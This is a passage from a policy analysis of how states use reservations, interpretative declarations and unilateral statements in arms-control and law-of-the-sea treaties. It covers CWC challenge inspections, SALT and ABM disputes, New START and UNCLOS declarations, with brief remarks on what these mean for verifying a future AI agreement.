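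A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspection can take place at any facility on the other party's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in Monterey, California. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, writes in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* that the parties should first try to resolve their doubts through consultation whenever possible. The suspected party cannot veto a request. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, but this requires the votes of three-quarters of its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

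The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its articles but allows reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with its object and purpose, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII Reservations*. The annexes are as binding as the articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*. The duty to accept challenge inspections is in Article IX, while most of the procedure is in the Verification Annex. A party therefore cannot exclude challenge inspections by reservation, but it may be able to alter how they work on its territory.

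### How managed access works

Managed access lets a host protect secrets during a challenge inspection without refusing the inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure.

The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country's point of entry. If the host proposes a different site boundary from the one the accuser drew, the two sides negotiate. Meanwhile, the host must begin recording the vehicles that leave, and inspectors can then take over the monitoring of exits. The host must admit the team to the area the accuser named within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Inspectors then have up to 84 hours on site, unless the host agrees to extend this.

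Inside the boundary, inspectors and the host negotiate access to each place. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, and can ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into a particular area.

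A host that uses these protections to give less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. If it will not open a laboratory, for example, it might let inspectors take samples from the drains outside. The inspectors' report also describes how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments will learn if a host covered up most of the site.

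The annex also requires a host to allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches, but the host may not use those rules to hide a violation. A government that required a warrant could therefore cite wording that all the parties had accepted.

Chemical evidence suits this procedure because residues can remain in pipes and soil long after someone empties a tank. A host that logs off its computers therefore hides relatively little from a chemical inspector. In a data centre, the computers hold most of the evidence, so an AI agreement that copied the list of permitted protections could leave inspectors with little to examine. The 108-hour limit would also give an operator far more time to delete logs than the draft agreement's 24 hours.

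### Statements by China, Iran and others

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, the depositary's record, includes statements on verification from several governments:

| State and date | Position on verification | Related rule in the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 1993 and April 1997 | Nobody may abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons | The Executive Council can stop an abusive request |
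| Cuba, April 1997 | Inspectors going to the US base at Guantánamo Bay must enter through a place that Cuba chooses | Each party designates its points of entry |
| Pakistan, October 1997 | As China, but also protecting economic interests | Managed access covers confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons |
| Iran, November 1997 | Iran may withdraw if its confidential information is disclosed in breach of the Convention, or if parties receive unequal treatment | A party may withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests |

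China hardened its wording between signature and ratification. In 1993 it said that parties "should not" abuse challenge inspections, and warned that abuse would discourage states from joining. In 1997 it changed this to "shall not" and added that it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security. Neither version defines abuse or specifies who decides whether it has occurred.

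China declared that challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention must not be abused, but it did not say who decides whether an inspection is abusive. If the Executive Council decides, the statement adds almost nothing to the Convention. If China decides, it has claimed a right to refuse inspections, which would be an invalid reservation to Article IX. China's wording is too general to overcome the presumption against finding a prohibited reservation in the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties, so the safer conclusion is that China stated a concern and kept its legal position vague. Pakistan's declaration that it would "never allow" anyone to compromise its sovereignty and national security is more absolute, but it does not claim a power to refuse inspections either.

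In its declaration, Iran "reserves" the right to withdraw, which the Convention already gives every party, and lists events that it might consider serious enough to use that right. The declaration could still influence inspectors, who would know that a leak might give Iran a reason to leave. Iran also calls for inspection equipment to be commercially available to all parties without restrictions, presumably so that no host would have to accept instruments it could not buy and examine.

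*Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*, in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank treaty database, lists no objection to any of these statements. The other parties' silence does not commit them to China's view of abuse, but they have not given their own view either.

By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to China Daily. This is good evidence that its declaration did not obstruct routine inspections. But the figures have no bearing on challenge inspections, which were the subject of the declaration's specific complaint.

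### The American conditions and the 1998 law

In 1996, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention with seven conditions and eleven declarations (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*). The full Senate did not vote on the Convention until 24 April 1997, when it consented by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. The Clinton administration deposited the American ratification the next day.

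Many of the conditions concerned money, reports to Congress or domestic policy, but three bore directly on inspections and reservations. The Senate asserted its constitutional right to attach reservations despite Article XXII. It required a search warrant when an American owner refused to consent to an inspection, and for a challenge inspection this had to be a criminal warrant based on probable cause. It also prohibited sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

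Only the condition on samples appears in the depositary's record, where the United States is listed as having ratified "subject to" it. The OPCW has a network of designated laboratories that can analyse samples away from the inspected site (WFUNA, *OPCW Study Guide*, 2025, a briefing for student delegates). The United States ruled out using any of those laboratories outside its territory. This condition does not interpret anything, and under the Guide's test it is a reservation to the Verification Annex.

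The reservation is probably compatible with the Convention's object and purpose, though this is open to argument. Inspectors can still obtain a result by analysing samples on site or sending them to a designated laboratory within the United States, which has to pass the same OPCW proficiency tests as the others. But the reservation weakens confidence when another party has accused the United States of cheating, because the accuser would have to rely on a laboratory in the country it suspects. No party objected within the usual twelve months.

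Congress went further in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The Act repeats the rule on samples and also lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the President determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The United States could not have obtained this power through a reservation, because the duty to admit a challenge inspection is in Article IX and Article XXII prohibits reservations to the Convention's articles.

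A domestic statute does not change a state's treaty obligations, and under the Vienna Convention a state may not use its own law to justify failing to perform them. If a President used the 1998 power to block an inspection that the Chemical Weapons Convention required, the refusal would be legal in the United States but would breach the treaty. There is no public report of a President doing so. Other governments can still see from the statute that American compliance may depend on a presidential decision. They had no formal opportunity to respond to the statute, but would have had one if the United States had sent a declaration through the depositary.

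The sequence also delayed inspections. OPCW teams began visiting American commercial plants only in 2000, three years after the United States joined, because Congress and federal agencies took that long to finish the domestic rules. Chemical companies in other countries had received inspectors since the Convention's early days.

### The absence of challenge inspections

No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years. Only inspectors specially designated for the task may take part in one, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The OPCW has run training exercises, but nobody has tested managed access against a host that had something to hide.

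Some governments distrusted each other despite the lack of requests. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. Other parties accused it of keeping and using chemical weapons, but they still relied on consultations and special investigation teams instead of making a request.

A government may hesitate to request an inspection because it may have to reveal intelligence about the site, and the accused may retaliate with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared it. Declarations such as China's may make a request politically harder by announcing in advance that the host will treat some requests as abuse. However, the other deterrents would exist without these declarations, and nothing in the public record shows that a declaration stopped a request.

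The American exceptions are just as untested, because no one has requested a challenge inspection in the United States. A request would require the President to decide whether to refuse the inspection, and the accuser might have to decide whether to trust an American laboratory.

### China's statement on the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Seismic stations and other sensors are used to monitor for signs of an explosion. The treaty also provides for an on-site inspection if a party requests one and at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve. During the negotiations, China wanted approval to be hard to get. It also objected to governments basing requests on their own intelligence, because the United States had much better satellites and sensors than most other states.

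The final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets parties use information from their own technical systems, provided that they respect international law and the sovereignty of other states. When China signed in September 1996, it declared that it supported verification under the treaty but firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, "including the use of espionage or human intelligence", to infringe its sovereignty or harm its legitimate security interests.

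This is more specific than China's statements on chemical weapons, since it identifies a kind of evidence. The treaty refers to national *technical* means, so China could argue that a request for an inspection cannot rely on reports from spies. Another party could accept that and still dispute how it applies when an informant tells a government where to point a satellite. The image comes from a technical system, but the government would not have had it without the informant.

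Nobody has had to resolve this, because the treaty has never entered into force. It must first be ratified by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated. China and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In September 2026, after Tonga joined, Italy put the total at 179 ratifications. The sensors already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

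### What continued membership leaves open

None of the governments that filed statements on chemical inspections had left the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025. West Germany and Italy also stayed in the NPT, despite holding interpretations of it that their allies had not fully endorsed. States can therefore make declarations about inspections and remain long-term members, and other parties tolerated these declarations even when they were vague or self-serving.

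It is harder to show that the declarations kept any state in the treaties. The best evidence comes from West Germany, which said in advance that it needed a negotiated agreement with the IAEA, waited for one and then ratified. But West Germany needed the agreement itself, and the declaration mainly announced that need. China might have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day without any statement about abuse of verification.

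Membership is also a poor measure of whether verification works. Iraq was a party to the NPT throughout the 1980s, while it secretly tried to build a bomb. Iran remained a party while it built Fordow without telling the Agency. If a declaration discouraged a request for inspection, or led inspectors to ask for less, a list of parties would not show it.

These examples are all treaties that governments managed to conclude, so they leave out cases where the disagreement over inspections was too great. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add visits, investigations and declarations of facilities. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. The negotiations collapsed, leaving no protocol to which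 the United States could have attached an interpretative declaration.

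## Unilateral statements in US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union had no tribunal to settle disagreements about what an arms treaty meant. Until 1988, they also had no regular inspections of each other's missile bases. They monitored each other with satellites and radars, and argued in a bilateral commission. In 1972, the United States published a definition that the Soviet Union had rejected. In 1985, it announced a new reading of a thirteen-year-old treaty. In 2010, the United States and Russia signed a treaty while publishing conflicting statements about it.

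### Three kinds of text in SALT I

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two accords in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years. The negotiators attached three kinds of text, which appear in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists:

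| Kind of text | How the delegations made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | The heads of both delegations initialled it | The dimensions of missile silos "will not be significantly increased" |
| Common understanding | One delegation made a statement and the other confirmed that it agreed | "Significantly increased" means by more than 10-15 per cent |
| Unilateral statement | One delegation spoke for its own government | The United States would treat certain larger missiles as "heavy" |

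Agreed statements and common understandings recorded what both governments accepted. Unilateral statements were closer to interpretative declarations, although the delegations made them during the negotiations rather than at ratification.

The Soviet delegation claimed in a unilateral statement that it could build extra missile submarines if America's NATO allies enlarged their fleets. This would have given the Soviet Union a right that was not in the text. American officials called the statement a "unilateral Soviet reservation", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*. The American delegation rejected it, and both sides repeated their positions on the day of signing.

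The US government then published the unilateral statements with the agreement in its official treaty series, as the full title of the State Department's *Limitation of strategic offensive arms, interim agreement and protocol* (1972) shows. A reader could easily have mistaken the statements for part of what the two sides had agreed.

### Heavy missiles and the SS-19

A larger missile can usually carry more or bigger warheads. American officials feared that large, accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, according to *SALT II*, an official Defense Department history. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. It prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but did not define either term.

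The American negotiators wanted to define a heavy missile by its volume but failed to get Soviet agreement. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the talks and later represented the United States on the joint commission, explained why in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said the Soviets knew how big their next missile would be and would not accept a definition that ruled it out.

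On the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore stated that the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. The Soviet delegation rejected this definition.

The Nixon administration nevertheless relied on the statement at home. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured a strong defence, complained that the accords let the Soviet Union expand its missile forces. In a message sent from Nixon's Moscow trip, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger suggested replying that the Soviets were "on notice by our unilateral statement" that much larger missiles could endanger the agreement. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird later wrote to Jackson that the Soviets could enlarge their light missiles by only about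 30 per cent.

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in 1973, as a replacement for the SS-11, its largest light missile. American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate the new missile's size with enough confidence to question the Soviets, according to CIA's *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*. The following table combines Laird's percentage with figures from Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a conservative think tank's critique of the accords:

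| Missile or limit | Volume in cubic metres |
|---|---|
| SS-11 | 69 |
| American dividing line between light and heavy | 70 |
| SS-11 plus 30 per cent | About 90 |
| SS-19 | About 100 |

The SS-19 was about 45 per cent larger than the SS-11, so it was heavy by either American measure, but the Soviets had accepted neither measure. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing for President Gerald Ford, Kissinger (1975) also wrote that the United States had never told the Soviets what "significantly" meant. This conflicts with the Heritage Foundation's account that the Americans had given notice of the 70-cubic-metre line. Kissinger concluded that there was "little legal basis" for alleging a violation.

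The agreed limit on silos did not settle the matter either, because the two sides had never specified whether a silo could grow by 15 per cent in one dimension or in both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. A 15 per cent increase in depth alone adds 15 per cent to the volume, the same increase in diameter alone adds 32 per cent, and both together add 52 per cent. If a missile the size of the SS-11 grew in the same proportions as its silo, the most generous reading would allow it to reach about 105 cubic metres, slightly more than the volume of the SS-19.

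The Soviets did not need that reading. They had deepened some silos by 15 per cent and used the existing space better, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975) meeting where Ford's advisers discussed the problem. Kissinger called the Soviet conduct legal and pointed out that the United States could fit its own larger missile, the planned MX, into its silos the same way. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found it ironic that the United States would then be violating its own unilateral statement, while the Soviets, who had never accepted it, would not. He said such statements "make you feel good, but not much else".

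When the United States raised the SS-19 with the Soviets in early 1975, the Soviets answered that the silo limit was enough to keep light missiles from becoming heavy. The two governments then moved the question to the SALT II negotiations, where they agreed to define heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver towards its target. They set the dividing line at the SS-19, so the missile that the American statement was meant to exclude became the largest light missile. SALT II also limited increases in silo volume to 32 per cent, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it increases its volume by that amount.

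The military consequences were considerable. By the mid-1970s, the United States had finished deploying its multiple-warhead Minuteman III and had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The SS-19, which carried up to six warheads, contributed to this growth.

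The episode also damaged confidence in arms control. Graybeal recalled being asked in Congress whether the SS-19 had violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it had not violated the text. At the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn said the Soviets had "rubbed our noses" in the earlier statement and worried that SALT II would repeat the mistake. He wanted either the Soviets to accept the American understandings or the Senate to make any breach of them grounds for ending the treaty.

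Much of this damage came from administration officials presenting the statement to senators as a restraint on Soviet missiles. It had been reasonable to use the statement to tell the Soviets what the United States wanted. When the Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II in November 1979, it sorted its proposed conditions into those that concerned only the United States, those that required notice to the Soviets and those that required Soviet agreement. The full Senate never voted on the treaty, because President Jimmy Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

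American negotiators also became more careful about unilateral promises. In later talks, the Soviets offered to issue a unilateral statement recording a 50 per cent cut in their throw-weight. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, doubted that this would be formal enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) put a throw-weight ceiling in the treaty itself.

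### When a statement helps the other side

Another American statement from 1972 gave the Soviets a defence against a charge of violating the ABM Treaty. The treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles or in a similar role. The United States unilaterally stated how it interpreted this ban, and exempted radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. In 1973 and 1974, it saw signs that the Soviets were using a radar from their SA-5 air-defence system to track ballistic missiles during tests.

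The Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or measurement. Kissinger told Ford that the activity might violate the treaty even though it was consistent with the American statement. The Soviets stopped soon after the United States complained, but the exemption had made the complaint harder to press.

At the 1979 hearing, Senator Jacob Javits suggested a better use for unilateral statements. A government could announce its own plans, such as sharing nuclear information with its European allies, and the other side could then object or ratify knowing this. Graybeal agreed this could be useful but warned against treating silence as agreement.

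A state that declares what it will show inspectors is describing its own conduct, so it can act on its reading until the other party persuades it to change. The US heavy-missile statement lacked this advantage because it was about what the Soviets could build. They could ignore it and deploy the SS-19, leaving the United States to complain or withdraw.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance and work out procedures. It started work in Geneva in 1973 and normally met twice a year. Each government appointed a commissioner, and there was no neutral chair, so the commission could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

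The commission sometimes turned a unilateral position into a shared one. In 1972, the United States had given the Soviets a list of ABM test ranges that omitted the Kamchatka Peninsula. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. When a new ABM radar appeared on Kamchatka in 1975, they said a test range had existed there when they signed the treaty. Through the commission, the United States got the Soviets to confirm that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only ABM test ranges, and the two sides clarified how either could establish another.

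The commission also let governments compromise without abandoning their interpretations. The United States put large shelters over missile silos while modernising them, and the Soviets complained that this was illegal concealment. The Americans insisted that the shelters only kept out bad weather, but reduced the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

The commission's discussions were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought this made the exchanges more candid. But Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public was more likely to believe a specific accusation than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with it.

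The commission could not resolve every serious accusation. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on a country's periphery and face outward, and this one met neither condition. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The argument continued until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

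### The reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. It included work on lasers and other new weapons that might destroy missiles from space. Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited the parties from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land platforms. The treaty allowed a small number of fixed, land-based defences.

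For more than a decade, American officials had generally applied the prohibition to new technologies as well as old ones. In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a broader view of what it could test:

| System using new technology | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and land-based | Development and testing allowed, but no deployment without further agreement | The same |
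| Space-based or mobile | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed, but no deployment without further agreement |

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. Article II described an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so Sofaer argued that the treaty's prohibitions could be limited to those three components. The separate Agreed Statement D covered future systems "based on other physical principles" and required the parties to discuss limits on them before deployment. If Article V already covered such systems, he argued, the statement would be largely unnecessary.

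Sofaer also relied on the secret negotiating record, which he believed showed that the Soviets had resisted American proposals to restrict future technologies and had never clearly accepted the narrow reading. He argued that the narrow reading should not bind the United States if it did not bind the Soviets.

Opponents answered that "currently" implied the list could change and that the definition covered anything performing the same function. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose under the narrow reading, because it prevented a party from deploying a land-based laser at a site where the treaty allowed ordinary interceptors. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, but Nitze, who had served under him, came to support it.

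Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, examined the evidence in three speeches in March 1987. He found that officials had told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty prohibited the development and testing of mobile and space-based systems using new technologies. Senator James Buckley had voted against the treaty partly for that reason. Nunn also argued that both governments' later conduct was consistent with the narrow reading. He found some ambiguity in the negotiating record, but not enough to justify Sofaer's conclusion.

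Nunn had the stronger case because his reading gave each part of the text a function and matched what the administration had said when it sought the Senate's consent. Sofaer's best argument, about reciprocity, was that what American officials tell senators does not bind the other party, so a President could be held at home to a restriction that the Soviets had never accepted. But by 1985 the Soviets were publicly insisting on the narrow reading, which made this less of a problem.

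The Soviets wanted tighter limits. They proposed allowing research on space-based ABM weapons only up to the construction of mock-ups or models, according to CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. The two governments argued about this mainly at summits and in separate arms talks rather than in the Standing Consultative Commission.

The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one. Congress reinforced this in late 1987 by restricting money for tests that would depend on the broad reading. That December, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Senate consented to it in May 1988 on the condition that the United States would interpret the treaty according to the understanding the President and Senate shared at the time. That understanding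 would be based first on the text and the Senate's resolution, and then on the administration's authoritative statements. A President who wanted a different interpretation would need the Senate's consent or a new law.

Reagan ratified the treaty but objected that a Senate condition could not change the President's constitutional powers. The condition applied only to that treaty. It addressed the problem that arose in 1985, when officials abandoned a reading that an earlier administration had given senators and that the Soviets supported. The SS-19 problem was different because officials in 1972 had given senators a reading that the Soviets rejected.

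In July 1993, the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was correct. The United States had never acted on the broad reading. It left the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, so it no longer needed a favourable interpretation to build the defences it wanted.

### Missile defence and New START

Moscow had been trying to tie cuts in offensive weapons to limits on missile defences since before the Soviet Union collapsed. In June 1991, shortly before signing START I, it stated that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify its own withdrawal from START I. The United States replied that actions permitted by the ABM Treaty would not justify withdrawal. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia abandoned START II, a later agreement that had never entered into force, but stayed in START I until it expired in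 2009.

The two countries signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010. Each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty placed only one direct restriction on missile defence. Neither side could convert offensive missile launchers to hold interceptors, except for a few that the United States had already converted.

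Russia said in a published statement that New START could remain viable only if the United States did not expand or improve its missile defences. It added that a build-up threatening Russia's nuclear forces could justify withdrawal. The United States took note of this statement and said in its own that its defences were not meant to affect the strategic balance with Russia and that it intended to keep improving them.

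The Senate consented to New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. It required the President to include in the instrument of ratification an understanding that the Russian statement imposed no legal obligation on the United States. The understanding also said that any further limits on missile defence would need a treaty amendment and the Senate's consent, even if the treaty's joint commission had agreed to them. The Russian parliament took nearly the opposite view in its ratification law, which emphasised the preamble and treated a build-up of American missile defences as possible grounds for withdrawal.

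The two countries had not reconciled these positions when New START entered into force in February 2011. The United States increased its long-range interceptors in Alaska and California from 30 to 44 and opened a missile-defence site in Romania. Russia objected but did not withdraw. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline and extended the treaty for five years in 2021. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

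The United States and Russia also disagreed about which US launchers and bombers counted toward New START's limits. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers so that they would no longer count, but Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's equivalent of the earlier commission, discussed the problem without resolving it. This dispute threatened the bargain more directly than the statements on missile defence did, because it affected whether the United States was within the limits.

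The two sides paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume on its territory, citing Western travel restrictions. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, mainly blaming American hostility and support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready.

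Russia had reserved its position on missile defence for more than a decade, but it stopped inspections because of the war in Ukraine. Missile defence was therefore not the main reason for the breakdown.

### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | Was the matter within the treaty's limits? | What did the commission do? | What could each side see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 | Yes, because the ban on conversions depended on the meaning of "heavy" | Discussed it and left it to the SALT II negotiators | Satellites showed the silos, but estimating the missile's size took about two years |
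| ABM testing | Yes, because it affected a central prohibition | Little, because the argument took place elsewhere | American plans were largely public, while Soviet research was harder to follow |
| New START and missile defence | Almost entirely outside them | It could not impose new limits on defences | American deployments were public, and inspectors checked offensive forces until 2020 |

Disagreements were easiest to leave unresolved when they lay outside the treaty's limits. Under New START, the United States could add interceptors while Russia still received the inspections and warhead limits it had been promised. With the SS-19, by contrast, the United States lost a restriction it had thought important. The Interim Agreement survived because both sides still valued its launcher limits and were already negotiating a replacement. On ABM testing, opposition in Congress kept the administration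 from acting on its reading of the treaty until a new President abandoned that reading.

The commissions worked best on practical matters such as shelters and test ranges, where a small change in conduct could satisfy the other side. They were less useful when a government wanted the freedom to build a particular weapon.

In all three disputes, each side could keep collecting evidence about the other while they argued. Both governments had designed SALT I so that they could verify it without entering each other's territory, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account. American satellites could still photograph silos even though the Soviet Union did not accept the American definition of "heavy". By contrast, if a party to an AI agreement declares that inspectors may not see its computer logs, the other party loses evidence it needs. The closest parallel is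 Russia's refusal in 2022 to resume New START inspections. The United States found Russia in violation of the treaty within six months.

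## Treaty clauses that allow declarations, and the alternatives

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about unilateral statements after making them, because their treaties had no rules on the subject. Negotiators can instead write a clause specifying which statements parties may file and when. The best-known example is in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties.

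### Articles 309 and 310 of the Law of the Sea Convention

Article 309 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea prohibits reservations unless another article expressly permits them. The negotiators had agreed on the Convention as a package in which, for example, coastal states gained control of fish and oil out to 200 nautical miles and naval powers kept rights of passage. A reservation could have let a state keep its gains and drop its concessions.

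Article 310 allows a state to make declarations, "however phrased or named", when it signs, ratifies or accedes, provided they do not purport to exclude or modify the legal effect of the Convention for that state. The treaty itself therefore contains the usual test for telling a declaration from a reservation. States have used the article often. Marine Regions' *Declarations and statements* (2013), a copy of a United Nations page, lists 65 parties that filed a declaration or statement at ratification or accession, although many of them were only choosing a court for future disputes.

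The Democratic Republic of the Congo made a declaration in April 2014, after the time limit and 25 years after it ratified. It reserved the right to interpret "any and all articles" with due regard to its sovereignty. The wording is almost identical to a statement Angola made when it signed in 1982, and the country even promised to give details at ratification, which had already happened. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, Britain, Finland and France all objected, according to the Dutch treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties inzake het recht van de zee*. All six cited the time limit and suspected that the statement was a prohibited reservation, and four also found it unclear. The depositary had circulated it on 29 April 2014, and the last three objections are dated 28 April 2015, just within the twelve months that states normally have to object to a reservation. The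 database lists no objection to Angola's statement, which was equally vague but on time.

Neither article gives anyone the job of removing an improper declaration. In a 2015 dispute over Palestine's accession, Canada noted that the depositary's role is administrative and that the parties decide legal questions for themselves. A declaration that breaches Article 310 can therefore stay on the record indefinitely.

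Several parties have made general statements to protect themselves against other states' declarations. Canada declared that not responding to a declaration does not mean accepting it, and Denmark that its silence means neither acceptance nor rejection. Bangladesh filed several declarations of its own and announced in the same document that it was not bound by any other state's. More practically, Chile reserves the right to respond with similar restrictions if another state restricts the passage of foreign warships.

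### Military exercises in exclusive economic zones

A coastal state controls fishing, drilling and some other activities in its exclusive economic zone, while other states keep the freedoms of navigation and overflight. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no explicit rule on whether a foreign navy may hold exercises there.

When Brazil signed in 1982, it declared that the Convention did not authorise such exercises without the coastal state's consent, particularly if they involved weapons or explosives, and it repeated this when it ratified in 1988. *Military Activities* (Sun, 2025), a chapter on the law of the zone, lists Bangladesh, Cabo Verde, Ecuador, India, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand and Uruguay as having taken similar positions. Germany declared the opposite, that a coastal state has no right to authorise exercises or even to be notified of them, and Italy, the Netherlands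 and Britain agreed. All four also protested that the consent declarations were inconsistent with Article 310, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website about the Convention.

The text does not address military uses of the zone because the negotiators could not agree on them. Malta and others wanted coastal states to have security rights there, while the naval powers wanted to move freely, so the conference left the issue out of its formal debate. The nearest provision is Article 58(1), which preserves navigation, overflight and other lawful uses of the sea "related to these freedoms". An earlier draft referred to uses related to "navigation and communication". A later drafting group broadened the phrase and added uses associated with operating ships and aircraft as examples. Naval powers argue that exercises have always been part of operating a warship.

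States that require consent can reply that the Convention reserves the zone for peaceful purposes. At the 1976 conference, Peru, Ecuador and Madagascar took this to exclude all military activity. The United States thought it excluded only aggressive activity, and a third group wanted to apply the United Nations Charter. Article 301 takes the third group's approach. It prohibits the threat or use of force, and an ordinary military exercise involves neither.

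The naval powers have the better reading, since the drafting changes favour them and the final text does not adopt the ban that some states wanted. Tommy Koh, the conference's former president, supported them in 1984. He acknowledged that the text does not clearly answer the question, but he recalled a general understanding that it would permit military activities. He also disagreed with Brazil's declaration (UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause*). Brazil could still answer that the negotiators never wrote this understanding down. Sun takes a middle position, arguing that a coastal state can challenge a foreign exercise only if it impedes the state's own rights in the zone. On that view, India could object to live firing in a busy fishing ground but not to every exercise.

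The two readings have coexisted for more than forty years, mainly because each side can act without the other's cooperation. In April 2021, an American destroyer sailed through India's zone near the Lakshadweep islands, and the US Navy announced that it had deliberately not asked for consent. India restated its position and raised its concerns through diplomatic channels, which preserved its legal claim without either side having to concede anything.

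Leaving conflicting interpretations unresolved has sometimes been dangerous. In 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over China's exclusive economic zone, killing the Chinese pilot. The two governments disagreed about whether the surveillance was lawful. But coastal states kept their rights to fish and oil whether or not they won the argument about foreign navies, so they had little reason to leave the Convention over it.

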